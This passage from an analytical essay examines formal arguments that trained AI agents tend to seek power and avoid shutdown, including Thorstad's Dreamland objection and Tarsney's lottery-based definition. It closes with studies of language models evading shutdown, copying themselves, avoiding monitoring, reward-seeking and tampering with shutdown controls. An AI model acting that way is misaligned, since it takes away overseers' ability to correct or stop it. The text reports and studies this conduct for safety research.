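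But we would still have to say what G0034 assigns numbers to. With ten presses after the first, survival is ahead by 1,024 to 1 if the numbers apply to sequences of screens, and isn't ahead at all if they also depend on the presses. We would also have to say which rearrangements count, as the six utilities with equal numbers in the death rows showed. The theorem supports a claim about survival here only if the system's behaviour depends on results, however it brings them about. A robot that twitches the same way whatever follows doesn't have this dependence. The dependence is a large part of the goal role, and it remains when we drop the word "utility".

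## Shutdown after training: a proof that puts the goal back

A theorem about reward functions doesn't settle how a trained system will behave, because the system may not pursue its training reward and designers don't choose that reward at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) accept both points in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, but try to prove a result about trained agents by changing what θ stands for. In the Montezuma's Revenge example, θ was the reward function engineers used in training. Here that function is fixed, and θ is the goal the agent has learned, which may differ from the training reward.

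In their title, "probable" means that power-seeking is likely to arise in trained agents, and "predictive" means that we can use it to predict what those agents will do in situations they never met in training.

### Goals that fit the training

The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state visited during training.

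In the game CoinRun, for example, the player runs through a level to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the far end in training, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, their agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Each goal is a list with one number per state. Krakovna and Kramar argue that training restricts only the numbers for visited states, so permuting the others produces another training-compatible goal. The closure condition then needs almost no further argument. Closure was hard to believe for objectives that a designer might write down, but it is more plausible here because training-compatible goals can include ones that nobody would write down.

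The argument also needs an unstated condition, that the agent can't get from a training state to an unvisited one. Suppose a training corridor has a door that the agent never opened. If a permutation puts a very high reward behind the door, walking past it is no longer optimal, so the permuted goal doesn't fit the training. CoinRun avoids this problem because no move in a level with the coin at the end leads to a level with the coin elsewhere.

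### Swapping shutdown with a state the agent can revisit

The agent now faces a new situation, where one action is certain to shut it down and the others lead elsewhere. It receives the shutdown state's reward once. Some of the other states are *recurrent*, meaning that under some policy the agent is certain to return to them, so it can receive their rewards repeatedly.

Later rewards count for less, so repeated visits may not be worth more than a single early one. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a recurrent state, where a visit on the first step counts as 1. If the agent arrives on its third step and can return every four steps, a discount factor of .9 gives V = .9² + .9⁶ + .9¹⁰ + …, or about 2.4. A discount factor of .5 gives about .27. V passes 1 when the discount factor is about .79 and grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

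Suppose a goal assigns R to shutdown and r to a recurrent state whose V is above 1, and shutting down is optimal. Then R is at least V × r, so R is greater than r unless both are zero, in which case swapping them changes nothing. After a swap, shutdown is worth r and repeated visits to the recurrent state are worth V × R. Since V × R is greater than R, and R is greater than r, shutting down is no longer optimal.

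Each recurrent state with V above 1 provides one such swap. Different swaps never produce the same goal, because each puts the largest of these rewards in a different place. If there are n such states, Theorem 3.6 applies with strength n. In each orbit, at least n goals then lead away from shutdown for every one that leads to it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead away from shutdown.

### Nine places to stay

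With nine revisitable states, this share is 90 per cent. Suppose the agent can move to any of the nine in one step and stay there. Each goal gives a reward of 100 to one of the ten states, counting shutdown, and 1 to the others, so there are ten goals. Under nine of them, the agent avoids shutdown by going to the state worth 100 and staying there. Under the tenth, the agent shuts down, because shutdown is worth 100 and staying for ever in a state worth 1 has a total value of only 10 with a discount factor of .9.

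If the discount factor is .995, however, staying in a state with a reward of 1 has a value of 200, and the agent avoids shutdown under the tenth goal too. It would do the same if there were only one revisitable state, where the theorem guarantees just 50 per cent. So the number of places to stay hardly matters for a patient agent, because it gets the shutdown reward only once but can keep collecting reward elsewhere indefinitely.

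Turner and colleagues had instead modelled shutdown as a state that repeats forever. In their version, the tenth goal leads to shutdown no matter how patient the agent is, and the share stays at 90 per cent.

The difference also makes the result sensitive to the sign of the rewards. If we subtract 101 from every reward in the example, one state is worth −1 and the others −100. With a discount factor of .995, staying on the state worth −1 gives a total of −200, while shutting down gives −100 at worst, so the agent now shuts down under all ten goals. In Turner and colleagues' model, subtracting a constant from every reward changes nothing. Krakovna and Kramar rule out negative rewards by assumption, but designers commonly give a small penalty for each step to encourage speed, and an agent might learn a goal with a similar penalty.

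### What the proof assumes

The paper ends with a list of simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any training state.

The definition of the shutdown setting also assumes that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training. If designers had rehearsed shutdown with the agent, training would restrict the reward for shutdown, and swapping that reward could turn a goal consistent with training into one that isn't. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that has practised being switched off, which is one of the more obvious precautions.

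Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which they define as "a set of internal representations of favored and disfavored outcomes". For simplicity, they treat learning such a set as equivalent to learning a reward function. Their definition uses the internal-representation sense, one of the four senses of "having a goal". Neither Theorem 3.6 nor the theorem about optimal policies requires a goal in this sense.

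We can test how much the proof depends on this assumption by replacing the goal with a bare label, such as the number on a die. The counting would be unaffected, but the swap would fail, because exchanging two faces of a die doesn't move a reward from shutdown to another state. However, the swap requires only numbers attached to states, and these could be entirely outside the agent.

Only the last step of the proof, from the set of goals to what the agent does, requires the agent to have a goal. Imagine an agent that has memorised an action for every training state and presses the first button in any other state. Its training-compatible set is the same as that of a goal-directed agent with the same training behaviour, and at least 90 per cent of the goals in it still favour avoiding shutdown. If the first button is the shutdown button, the agent shuts down anyway. This step is easy to miss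 in the paper's notation, which defines the decision procedure as an algorithm that produces an optimal policy on the training data. The proof needs a policy that is also optimal in the new situation.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter thought that it was a mistake to talk about internal representations and that the argument would work without them. The commenter was right about the mathematics, which requires only that the agent behave in the new situation *as if* it maximised some goal in the set. But that condition is very weak, because shutting down is optimal for some goals in the set, and so is heading for any of the nine other states. Even the agent that presses the first button can meet it. An internal goal would at least give us a reason to expect behaviour in training to carry over to new situations in an organised way, whereas without one the 90 per cent figure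 depends entirely on the random draw.

### One agent or an ensemble?

Two participants in another 2023 discussion disagreed about what θ parameterizes. One held that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem concerns an ensemble of agents. On this reading, a randomly chosen θ will probably produce an agent that seeks power, but we can infer little from this about any particular agent, because designers choose θ deliberately. The other replied that θ parameterizes the training procedure, and that the theorem wasn't about trained agents.

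The first participant gave the example of a game that can last up to a million steps, in which each possible reward function gives a reward for stopping at one particular step. At step 436, continuing is the better choice under 999,564 of the million reward functions. Engineers who want an agent that stops at step 436 can still choose the reward function that rewards stopping there.

The two soon agreed that they differed mainly in terminology. The second participant was formally right, as the Montezuma's Revenge example showed. But this supports the first participant's conclusion, because a count over training settings can only compare different policies.

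Krakovna and Kramar put θ inside the agent, but each agent still has only one θ. The 90 per cent is a share of the possible goals, and it becomes a probability for a particular agent only if training is equally likely to produce each of them. The first participant found it more reasonable to assume a random draw here than for reward functions. That is somewhat reasonable, because designers choose the reward function, while nobody chooses how an agent will value states it has never seen. But values that nobody chose aren't necessarily equally likely.

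### When the goals aren't equally likely

No uniform distribution exists over the whole set of training-compatible goals, because the set is unbounded. Doubling every number in a training-compatible goal gives another training-compatible goal. The argument requires only the weaker assumption that goals in the same orbit are equally likely.

Training methods have an *inductive bias*, which is a tendency to reach some solutions more often than others that also fit the data. The theorem no longer applies when this bias treats shutdown differently from the states we swap it with. The first participant remarked that any nontrivial inductive bias blocks the theorem, but that is slightly too strong. A bias towards smaller numbers, for instance, makes some orbits more likely than others without changing the shares within them.

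In the ten-goal example with a discount factor of .9, suppose training is nine times as likely to produce the goal that puts the 100 on shutdown as any one of the other nine. The agent then shuts down half the time. If that goal is 81 times as likely, the agent shuts down nine times in ten. If it is less likely than each of the others, the agent avoids shutdown more than nine times in ten.

Turner objected to the paper on these grounds, using a mouse in a maze as the counterexample. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. In new mazes, the trained mouse tended to go to that corner and was more strongly drawn to cheese once there. Turner had predicted roughly this, on the theory that agents come to pursue obvious correlates of whatever was rewarded. But the training-compatible set also includes goals that reward the mouse for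 sitting in the bottom-left square of every new maze, and most goals in the set lead to neither the corner nor the cheese. Drawing a goal uniformly from the set therefore gives almost no probability to the mouse's actual behavior.

Krakovna agreed that the set can't generally predict how a network will behave in new situations, but said it can still predict power-seeking. Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from the assumptions but still denied that they were likely to hold. A rough prediction can be right when finer ones are wrong, but the predictions about mazes and shutdown both come from the uniform draw. If the draw is badly wrong about mazes, we need another reason to trust it about shutdown. As one such reason, Krakovna suggested that an agent pursuing correlates of past reward would probably seek power too, since power is correlated with a lot of reward. This may be true, but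 it is the older argument about useful means, which the count does not strengthen.

Krakovna also said the result was meant for standard reinforcement learning, not for language models, though some version might hold for models after further training.

### What training selects

Later experiments give some support to the assumption that agents learn goals, but they count against a uniform draw. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents had one training stage, and others had a second stage with another object. Brown and Young then placed 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. For each agent, they fitted a score for every object and tested the scores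 on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The scores correctly identified the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of these pairs.

The training didn't require the agents to treat unfamiliar pairs consistently, so their consistency is evidence of something like a goal, at least in the sense of a description that predicts behaviour. It doesn't show that the agents represent the goal internally.

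Training an agent to reach red crosses doesn't fix how it should value a blue cross against a blue ring, so swapping those two values still gives a training-compatible goal. If goals were drawn uniformly from the training-compatible set, half of such agents would prefer the ring. Brown and Young found instead that agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with the training object, and that shape usually mattered more than colour. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could substantially change the agent's final preferences, although the definition of the training-compatible set doesn't depend on order.

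In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) worked out how reinforcement learning makes a trait more or less common in a language model's outputs. A trait is any property they can score, such as deferring to a user's suggestion. Let s be an output's score for the trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies that output's probability. If each output keeps its score, the change in the average score is the covariance of ω and s, a result biologists know as the Price equation.

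Suppose 10 per cent of outputs have the trait, and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as probable. The covariance is then .05, and the trait's share rises to 15 per cent. If no outputs have the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread, even if it would have been highly rewarded. Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model. They rewarded the model only for correct answers to arithmetic questions, some of which came with a misleading hint. The formula closely tracked the change in how much wrong hints swayed the model.

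Applied to goals, the formula implies that if two goals earn the same rewards in training, and every update multiplies the probability of their corresponding outputs by the same factor, the ratio between them never changes. A goal that starts out a thousand times as common as the other stays a thousand times as common. Training of this kind could produce a uniform draw only from a uniform start, and a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of human text is far from uniform.

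In practice, training updates can be much more likely to produce one way of thinking than another, even if both eventually earn the same reward. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, presents a mathematical model that compares reward-seeking, or thinking about how to get reward, with ordinary skill at the task. Either can eventually earn a perfect score. Which one takes over depends on how common each is at the start, how well it works at first, how quickly it improves, and how far the improvement carries over to other environments. If reward-seeking has an initial advantage and carries over well, enough variety in training can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare. The post acknowledges that many of the model's assumptions are unrealistic.

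Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and the paper reports testing it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This does not support a uniform draw from the goals that fit the training, which would require all these pressures to cancel out among those goals.

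Training also seems to select for different things in different systems. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader and another authority, such as its users, preferred different things. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. This suggests that we can't infer a model's goal just from the fact that it went through reinforcement learning, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original finding.

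Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* comes closest to Krakovna and Kramar's picture. It describes a family of motivations that would all lead to the best possible performance in training, and argues that reward-seeking isn't privileged among them. But it doesn't assign them equal probabilities, and it mentions training techniques that could help the intended motivations compete.

Unlike some tests of language models, none of these studies gave agents a choice about shutdown, so we can't infer from them which way the real biases would move the 90 per cent. Pointing to inductive bias isn't enough to show that a trained agent would accept shutdown. In the ten-goal example, a ninefold bias towards valuing shutdown most would only make the odds even, and whether training produces a bias that large depends on the agent and on what its designers trained it to do.

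## The Dreamland problem: can power be defined by counting options?

A system that avoids shutdown keeps more options open, and Turner's papers describe this as seeking power. The formal definition of power refers to goals. If we could define power by counting options instead, we could describe power-seeking without mentioning anyone's goals, but attempts to do this have trouble defining what counts as an option.

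### An average over goals

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single reward function R, they measure this ability by V(s), the largest discounted total that any policy can collect starting from state s. The power of s is then:

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of V(s) − R(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

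This scaling gives shutdown a power of 1/2 when each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If γ is .9, for example, an agent that has been shut down collects an average discounted total of 5. Subtracting the average first reward of .5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by .1/.9 gives .5. The right room's power is still 2/3. The left room's power is about .59, measured from the state where an agent can stay.

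These figures depend on the distribution. If we are certain that shutdown has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, shutdown has a power of 1 and both rooms have 0. Turner and colleagues therefore compare powers by permuting the distribution, and show that at least as many permutations give the right room more power as give it less. The comparison thus uses goals twice, in the average and in the permutations, but these goals are hypothetical. We can likewise judge a toolbox by how well it would serve for a range of jobs without thinking that it wants to do any of them.

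The 2022 theorem doesn't mention rewards, but Turner and Tadepalli rely on this average when they say that a trained policy seeks power. They connect the average to the theorem by remarking that an agent in a powerful state can generally reach many other states, and so has a larger set of outcomes available.

The action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state can reach every long-run destination that the other can, plus one more. But for most reward functions it is a detour, and the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3.

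An older measure, empowerment, does not use reward functions. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states an agent could observe after a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary and that the count can miss differences in control. For example, suppose an agent in each of two buildings goes through a left or right black door and then a left or right red door. In the first building, the choice of black door determines the red one, and in the second the choices are independent. Both buildings offer two possibilities at each step, so they have the same empowerment, but only the second lets the agent combine the left black door with the right red one. Counting whole paths would fix this, since the first building has two and the second has four. Turner and colleagues grant that empowerment could be adjusted in a way like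 this.

Both measures also need to account for what the agent knows how to do. There is a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the best possible policy with the one the agent would actually come up with. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a patient agent that can reach any of five final states has a power of 5/6. If it knows how to reach only three of them, its power is 3/4, and if it acts at random, its power is 1/2. Under this definition, an agent can gain power just by learning how to reach more states.

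### A large and harmless alternative

Thorstad tests the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Once inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option in either room. The theorem about optimal policies implies that at least as many permutations of any reward function favour Dreamland as favour either room. Suppose the rooms have three places to stay between them and Dreamland has 97. If all hundred rewards are different, the highest is in Dreamland in 97 per cent of arrangements, and a patient agent will go there.

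Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat is easy to remove, because designers can build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the Dreamland states are much the same and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but he points out that it abandons the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If replacing one state with 97 makes no difference to what the agent does, we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

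Under the second answer, we could still count groups of states that the agent values equally, as Turner did with featurised rewards. But the result then depends on how we group the states.

| States that must share a reward | Arrangements for Dreamland : for the rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 97 : 3 |
| All the Dreamland states | 1 : 3 |
| All the Dreamland states, and all the places in the rooms | 1 : 1 |

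A defender of the theorem needs to assume something like the second row, where differences between rooms matter and differences between sheep don't. This may well be true of the objectives people give to machines, but it depends on what those objectives distinguish, which we can't determine from a map of the environment. The device that recorded a dead agent's actions raised the same problem, because it created many states whose differences hardly anyone would care about.

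Thorstad aims his objections at the 2021 theorem and says that many of them should generalise to its successors. Under the 2022 results, the conclusion that agents would tend to enter Dreamland applies even more widely. Dreamland contains 32 separate copies of the three places in the rooms, so Theorem A.13 gives a tendency of strength 32 towards Dreamland for every decision rule that depends only on expected utilities, including those used by satisficers and Boltzmann choosers.

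The other answer is less of a problem for the 2022 theorem. If every allowed setting gives all the Dreamland states the same value, swapping one of those states with a room produces a setting that isn't allowed. The closure condition fails for these swaps, so Theorem 3.6 doesn't imply a tendency towards Dreamland. Someone can therefore accept the theorem and still deny that agents would go there.

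The drawback is that comparing the sizes of two sets can no longer establish retargetability, so researchers have to look at the training process. Turner has suggested doing this in simulations. In Minecraft, for example, researchers could reward agents for ending up in different parts of the world, and check whether moving the reward changes where the trained agents go. If a training process is hard to redirect with reasonable objectives, its retargetability isn't a reason to expect power-seeking. This would be a better test than counting states, though it would only cover the objectives that someone had tried.

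### What a permutation says about one agent

Thorstad's other main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to count. He returns to the original environment and the agent that values shutdown at 3, and lists its values for the eight states, starting with shutdown, as (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1).

There are 1,680 different ways to arrange these eight numbers. If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, shutdown is the unique best choice in only 321 of them, or about 19 per cent. But the agent has the original list, so it still shuts down. Thorstad calls facts about permutations "motivationally inert" because we can directly infer little, if anything, from them about how an agent will behave.

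He thinks the most natural alternative is to read the count as showing that an agent with these values is lucky to have them. With a slightly different design or training environment, it could easily have had one of the permuted lists, most of which lead away from shutdown. So if we trained many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber. Some people may have such values, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have been one of them. Giving him more crimes to choose from wouldn't make him more dangerous, though it would raise the share of arrangements that rank a crime highest. If he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, 18 of the 24 arrangements of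 the four values would rank a crime highest. With 99 possible crimes, the share would be 99 per cent.

In the 2022 theorem, the permutations may apply to the training reward, which is even further from the trained agent's motivation. But the theorem also requires that permuting the parameter would change what training produces, which is a substantive claim about how the agent came to be the way it is.

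We can see the difference by treating Thorstad's upbringing as a training process. Perhaps almost any upbringing would have made him helpful, even one that rewarded theft, so his upbringing isn't retargetable from helping to robbing, and Theorem 3.6 doesn't imply any tendency towards robbery. Or perhaps rewarding theft would have made him a thief, but his parents rewarded kindness. Then the theorem may well apply, and most permutations of the rewards may lead to crime, but he still won't rob the old lady, because his parents didn't choose the rewards at random.

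So the objection still applies to predictions about a particular agent. But in the second case, we can infer from retargetability that Thorstad's good character depended on his parents getting the rewards right. If they had got them wrong, nothing else in the process would have corrected the mistake.

### More ways to go wrong

Turner has defended the count by arguing, roughly, that the more ways designers could have made a mistake, the more likely it is a priori that they made one. He concludes that designers must either really know what they are doing or use processes that are somehow hard to get wrong.

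On this reading, the count is relevant to risk, but it measures the designers' ignorance. A stranger who knew only which actions were available to Thorstad might reasonably be wary of him. Someone who knew him would have better evidence and would give little weight to the number of crimes he could commit, although his psychology is the same in both cases.

A simple model shows how much the count can add to the risk. Suppose designers make a mistake with probability e, and a mistake leaves them with a random member of an orbit in which n settings lead to power-seeking for each one that doesn't. The chance of a power-seeking system is then e × n/(n + 1). If e is 1 per cent, this comes to .5 per cent when n is 1, about .96 per cent when n is 25, and just under 1 per cent when n is 10^182, a figure from one of Turner's toy examples. Raising n from 1 to 10^182 therefore only about doubles the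 risk, while cutting the chance of a mistake from 1 per cent to .1 per cent reduces it tenfold.

A smaller target is harder to hit, so e may depend on n to some extent, but the size of n exaggerates the difficulty. Picking out one possibility in 10^182 takes about 605 bits, or roughly one line of text, which designers can write. Whether training reliably gives a system the values that the line describes is a much harder question, and the count doesn't help to answer it. Mistakes, like learned goals, are also unlikely to be uniform over an orbit.

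### When more choices aren't more power

Defining power by options also raises the question of whether options are worth having. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that definitions of power tend to make its usefulness either trivial or doubtful. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and with no downside, it is trivially useful, as even birthday candles would be if having them had no downside. If power means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider and may make other people resentful, so it can be perfectly rational to prefer a curated set.

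Gallow then asks what we could predict about Sia, the superintelligent agent with unknown desires. He models this ignorance by drawing the value of each possible world independently from a distribution that is symmetric around a common average. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to seize the world's resources and the other is to count sheep.

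When there are three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, at least if the values are normally distributed. The expected value of an act that could lead to many different worlds is an average over those worlds, so it is less likely to be extremely high or low. In Gallow's illustration, the three acts have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen. Sia also tends to preserve its desires in many simple decisions, although Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

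The tendency closest to Turner's results is to favour choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are five prizes, the first has a one-in-five chance of being the best, so Sia waits with a probability of 80 per cent. The Pac-Man example uses the same counting argument, but counts endings instead of prizes.

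But Gallow shows that this is not a tendency to survive. In another game, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. Sia has eleven possible plans, since it can take the safe option in any one of the ten rounds or play roulette in all of them. Ten of the eleven start with roulette, because Sia has further choices only if it plays the first round and survives. So if Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan and stick to it, it will probably start by risking its life.

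So a tendency to make choices that may lead to more choices is different from a tendency to keep choices available. In most of the earlier examples the two coincided, since staying alive was both safe and the only way to have more options. Gallow concludes that whether Sia tries to stay alive depends sensitively on the details of its situation.

### Ranking positions by what an agent could bring about

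In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is right in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He defines an agent's power by the lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. In the simplest version, one position is more powerful than another if it allows every lottery the other does and at least one more.

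This definition doesn't mention goals or use permutations. If position X allows everything that Y does, then an agent that maximises expected utility can do at least as well in X as in Y, whatever its utility function. We don't have to imagine the agent with different values, so Thorstad's second objection doesn't apply. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about such an agent's utilities, it is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. On a stricter version of the definition, the more powerful position lets the agent improve on the other's lotteries in every direction, and any agent that isn't completely indifferent between outcomes will almost certainly choose it.

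Survival comes close to meeting the simpler condition. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and Tarsney supposes, with a little idealisation, that a living one could bring about the same lottery by doing nothing. The idealisation matters because, in Thorstad's example, an agent that enters a room can't shut itself down later, which is a real loss if it values shutdown at 3. Neither position's options include all of the other's, so the definition doesn't rank the two positions.

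Most real choices are like this, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. So Tarsney also considers versions that allow relabelling, as Turner's do. These rank more positions, but their predictions are weaker. Suppose going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped, going down includes the lottery that going up offers, plus a second one. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers 2 to 1. With unknown utilities, these preferences are equally likely, so the second lottery doesn't make going down more likely.

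Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose. His proof uses two positions, illustrated here with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with a chance of 1/9. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. The table shows the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get.

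| Agent's utilities | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly needs protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please needs help to get the one good outcome. Permuting the utilities can't settle which position is more powerful. Each agent's utilities have ten arrangements, which form an orbit. The first position is more powerful under every arrangement in one orbit, and the second is more powerful under every arrangement in the other, so there is no orbit-level tendency in either direction.

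Averaging can settle the comparison, but only once we choose a distribution over utilities. If each utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the best expected utility averages about .545 in the first position and .568 in the second. A distribution made up mostly of easily pleased agents would reverse the order. Turner and colleagues' measure can give every state a number because the distribution supplies the missing information about goals. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power based only on first principles will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict behaviour.

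He makes an exception for agents that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with absolute power could even choose Dreamland. So the gaps in the ranking matter less if we expect some future systems to have a good chance of such power, and more if those systems will exist among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

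Even absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, needn't reduce anyone else's power. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them could get any pizza they liked, so each has absolute power over the order. Their powers would conflict only if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way.

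## Language models steered by prompts: what can be measured without attributing desires

When training produces the behaviour, changing the setting means training again. A deployed language model is much easier to redirect. The network has learned to continue text, and usually also to follow instructions, so anyone can change what it does by typing something different. We can treat the model as a decision procedure whose parameter θ is the prompt, meaning all the text it receives before it responds. Then p(B | θ) is the probability that the response is of kind B.

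Changing a model's prompt, unlike training it on a new reward function, leaves its weights unchanged. If a model resists shutdown under one prompt and accepts it under another, the same model produces both behaviors, and we can check this by running it with each prompt.

### Two suffixes

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how far a short added text shifts what a model does. The study used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios in which a model could evade shutdown, copy itself, avoid monitoring or deceive someone. Hoscilowicz ran the scenarios once with a suffix that encourages such behaviour and once with a suffix that discourages it. A second language model, GPT-5.2, labelled a response "convergent" if it proposed or endorsed one of these strategies.

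The models were six versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, in two sizes (4B and 30B parameters). The Base versions were trained only to predict text, the Instruct versions were also trained to follow instructions, and the Thinking versions were trained to reason at greater length.

| Model | Convergent, encouraging suffix (%) | Convergent, discouraging suffix (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
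| 4B Base | 65.91 | 23.53 | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83 | 4.23 | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69 | 9.86 | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00 | 25.35 | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69 | 2.82 | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24 | 4.23 | 69.01 |

The gaps are large, and largest in the models trained to follow instructions. The small differences mean much less. Every percentage for the Instruct and Thinking models is a whole multiple of 1/71, so each rate seems to be based on 71 responses, not 76. If so, 2.82 per cent is two responses and 4.23 per cent is three. According to the paper's abstract, the larger models had lower rates under the discouraging suffix, but for the Instruct models the difference is one response. Hoscilowicz warns in the limitations against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

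Hoscilowicz gives no rate for the scenarios without a suffix, so we can't infer from the gap how the models behave without one. Some of the drop comes from refusals. The larger Instruct model refused about 20 per cent of the scenarios under the discouraging suffix and 13 per cent under the other.

### Why there is no orbit to count

The gap measures retargetability in a loose sense, since changing the setting redirects the model, but Theorem 3.6 requires permutations that turn settings into other settings. Turner and Tadepalli analysed only planning and reinforcement learning, and said that the theorem "might in some way apply" to the training of other networks. They didn't discuss prompts, and prompts have no natural set of permutations. Ten different words can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, but nearly all of these are gibberish. Swapping "stop" and "continue" would reverse some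 instructions, but there is no particular reason to choose that swap over countless others.

We could treat the two suffixes as bare labels, like the faces of the die. Averaged over the scenarios, all six models are more likely than not to give a convergent response under the encouraging suffix, and less likely than not under the discouraging one. The ratio is therefore 1 : 1 for every model, with no tendency either way. But this ratio depends on which suffixes the experimenter chose to write. If Hoscilowicz had written nine more encouraging suffixes that worked equally well, it would be 10 : 1.

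We can build a prompt that does have an orbit. It could list the ghost, the cherry and the apple with 10, 5 and 0 points, and ask the model to pick one. Rearranging the points gives six prompts, and we could check whether the model's choices follow the points. They might not, because a model could avoid anything called a ghost regardless of its points. If they did, the theorem would apply, but the prompt would then single out an outcome, as a goal does.

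Hoscilowicz's suffixes are also full of words about aims and intentions, although the paper treats "shutdown avoidance" and similar terms as evaluation labels for clusters of outputs and avoids inferring intent or drives. McDermott would probably have approved. We can go further and call the two suffixes G0034 and G0035 without changing any number in the table. But the mental vocabulary inside the suffixes is now part of the parameter, so replacing "objective" or "deception" there with a neutral code would give the model a different setting, and much of the gap would probably disappear.

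This doesn't show that the model has the states the words describe. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to an accomplished actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without revealing much about what the actor wants. They say that many studies of "scheming" fail to rule out a more mundane hypothesis, that models tend to follow instructions where they can. This hypothesis predicts that a suffix encouraging a kind of behaviour will tend to produce it.

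### Shortcuts nobody asked for

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to leave out the encouragement. They gave ten models seven computing tasks that a remote assistant might meet, such as dealing with a budget shortfall or finishing an analysis on a machine due to be switched off. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or tampering with the shutdown controls. The prompt didn't mention the shortcut, so the model had to find it in the files and tools. A program checked the final state of the system, so the main score didn't depend on a judge's reading of the text.

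Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table gives the count for each version. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state the counts for the baseline and the blocked version, and the other counts follow from the total and the differences they report.

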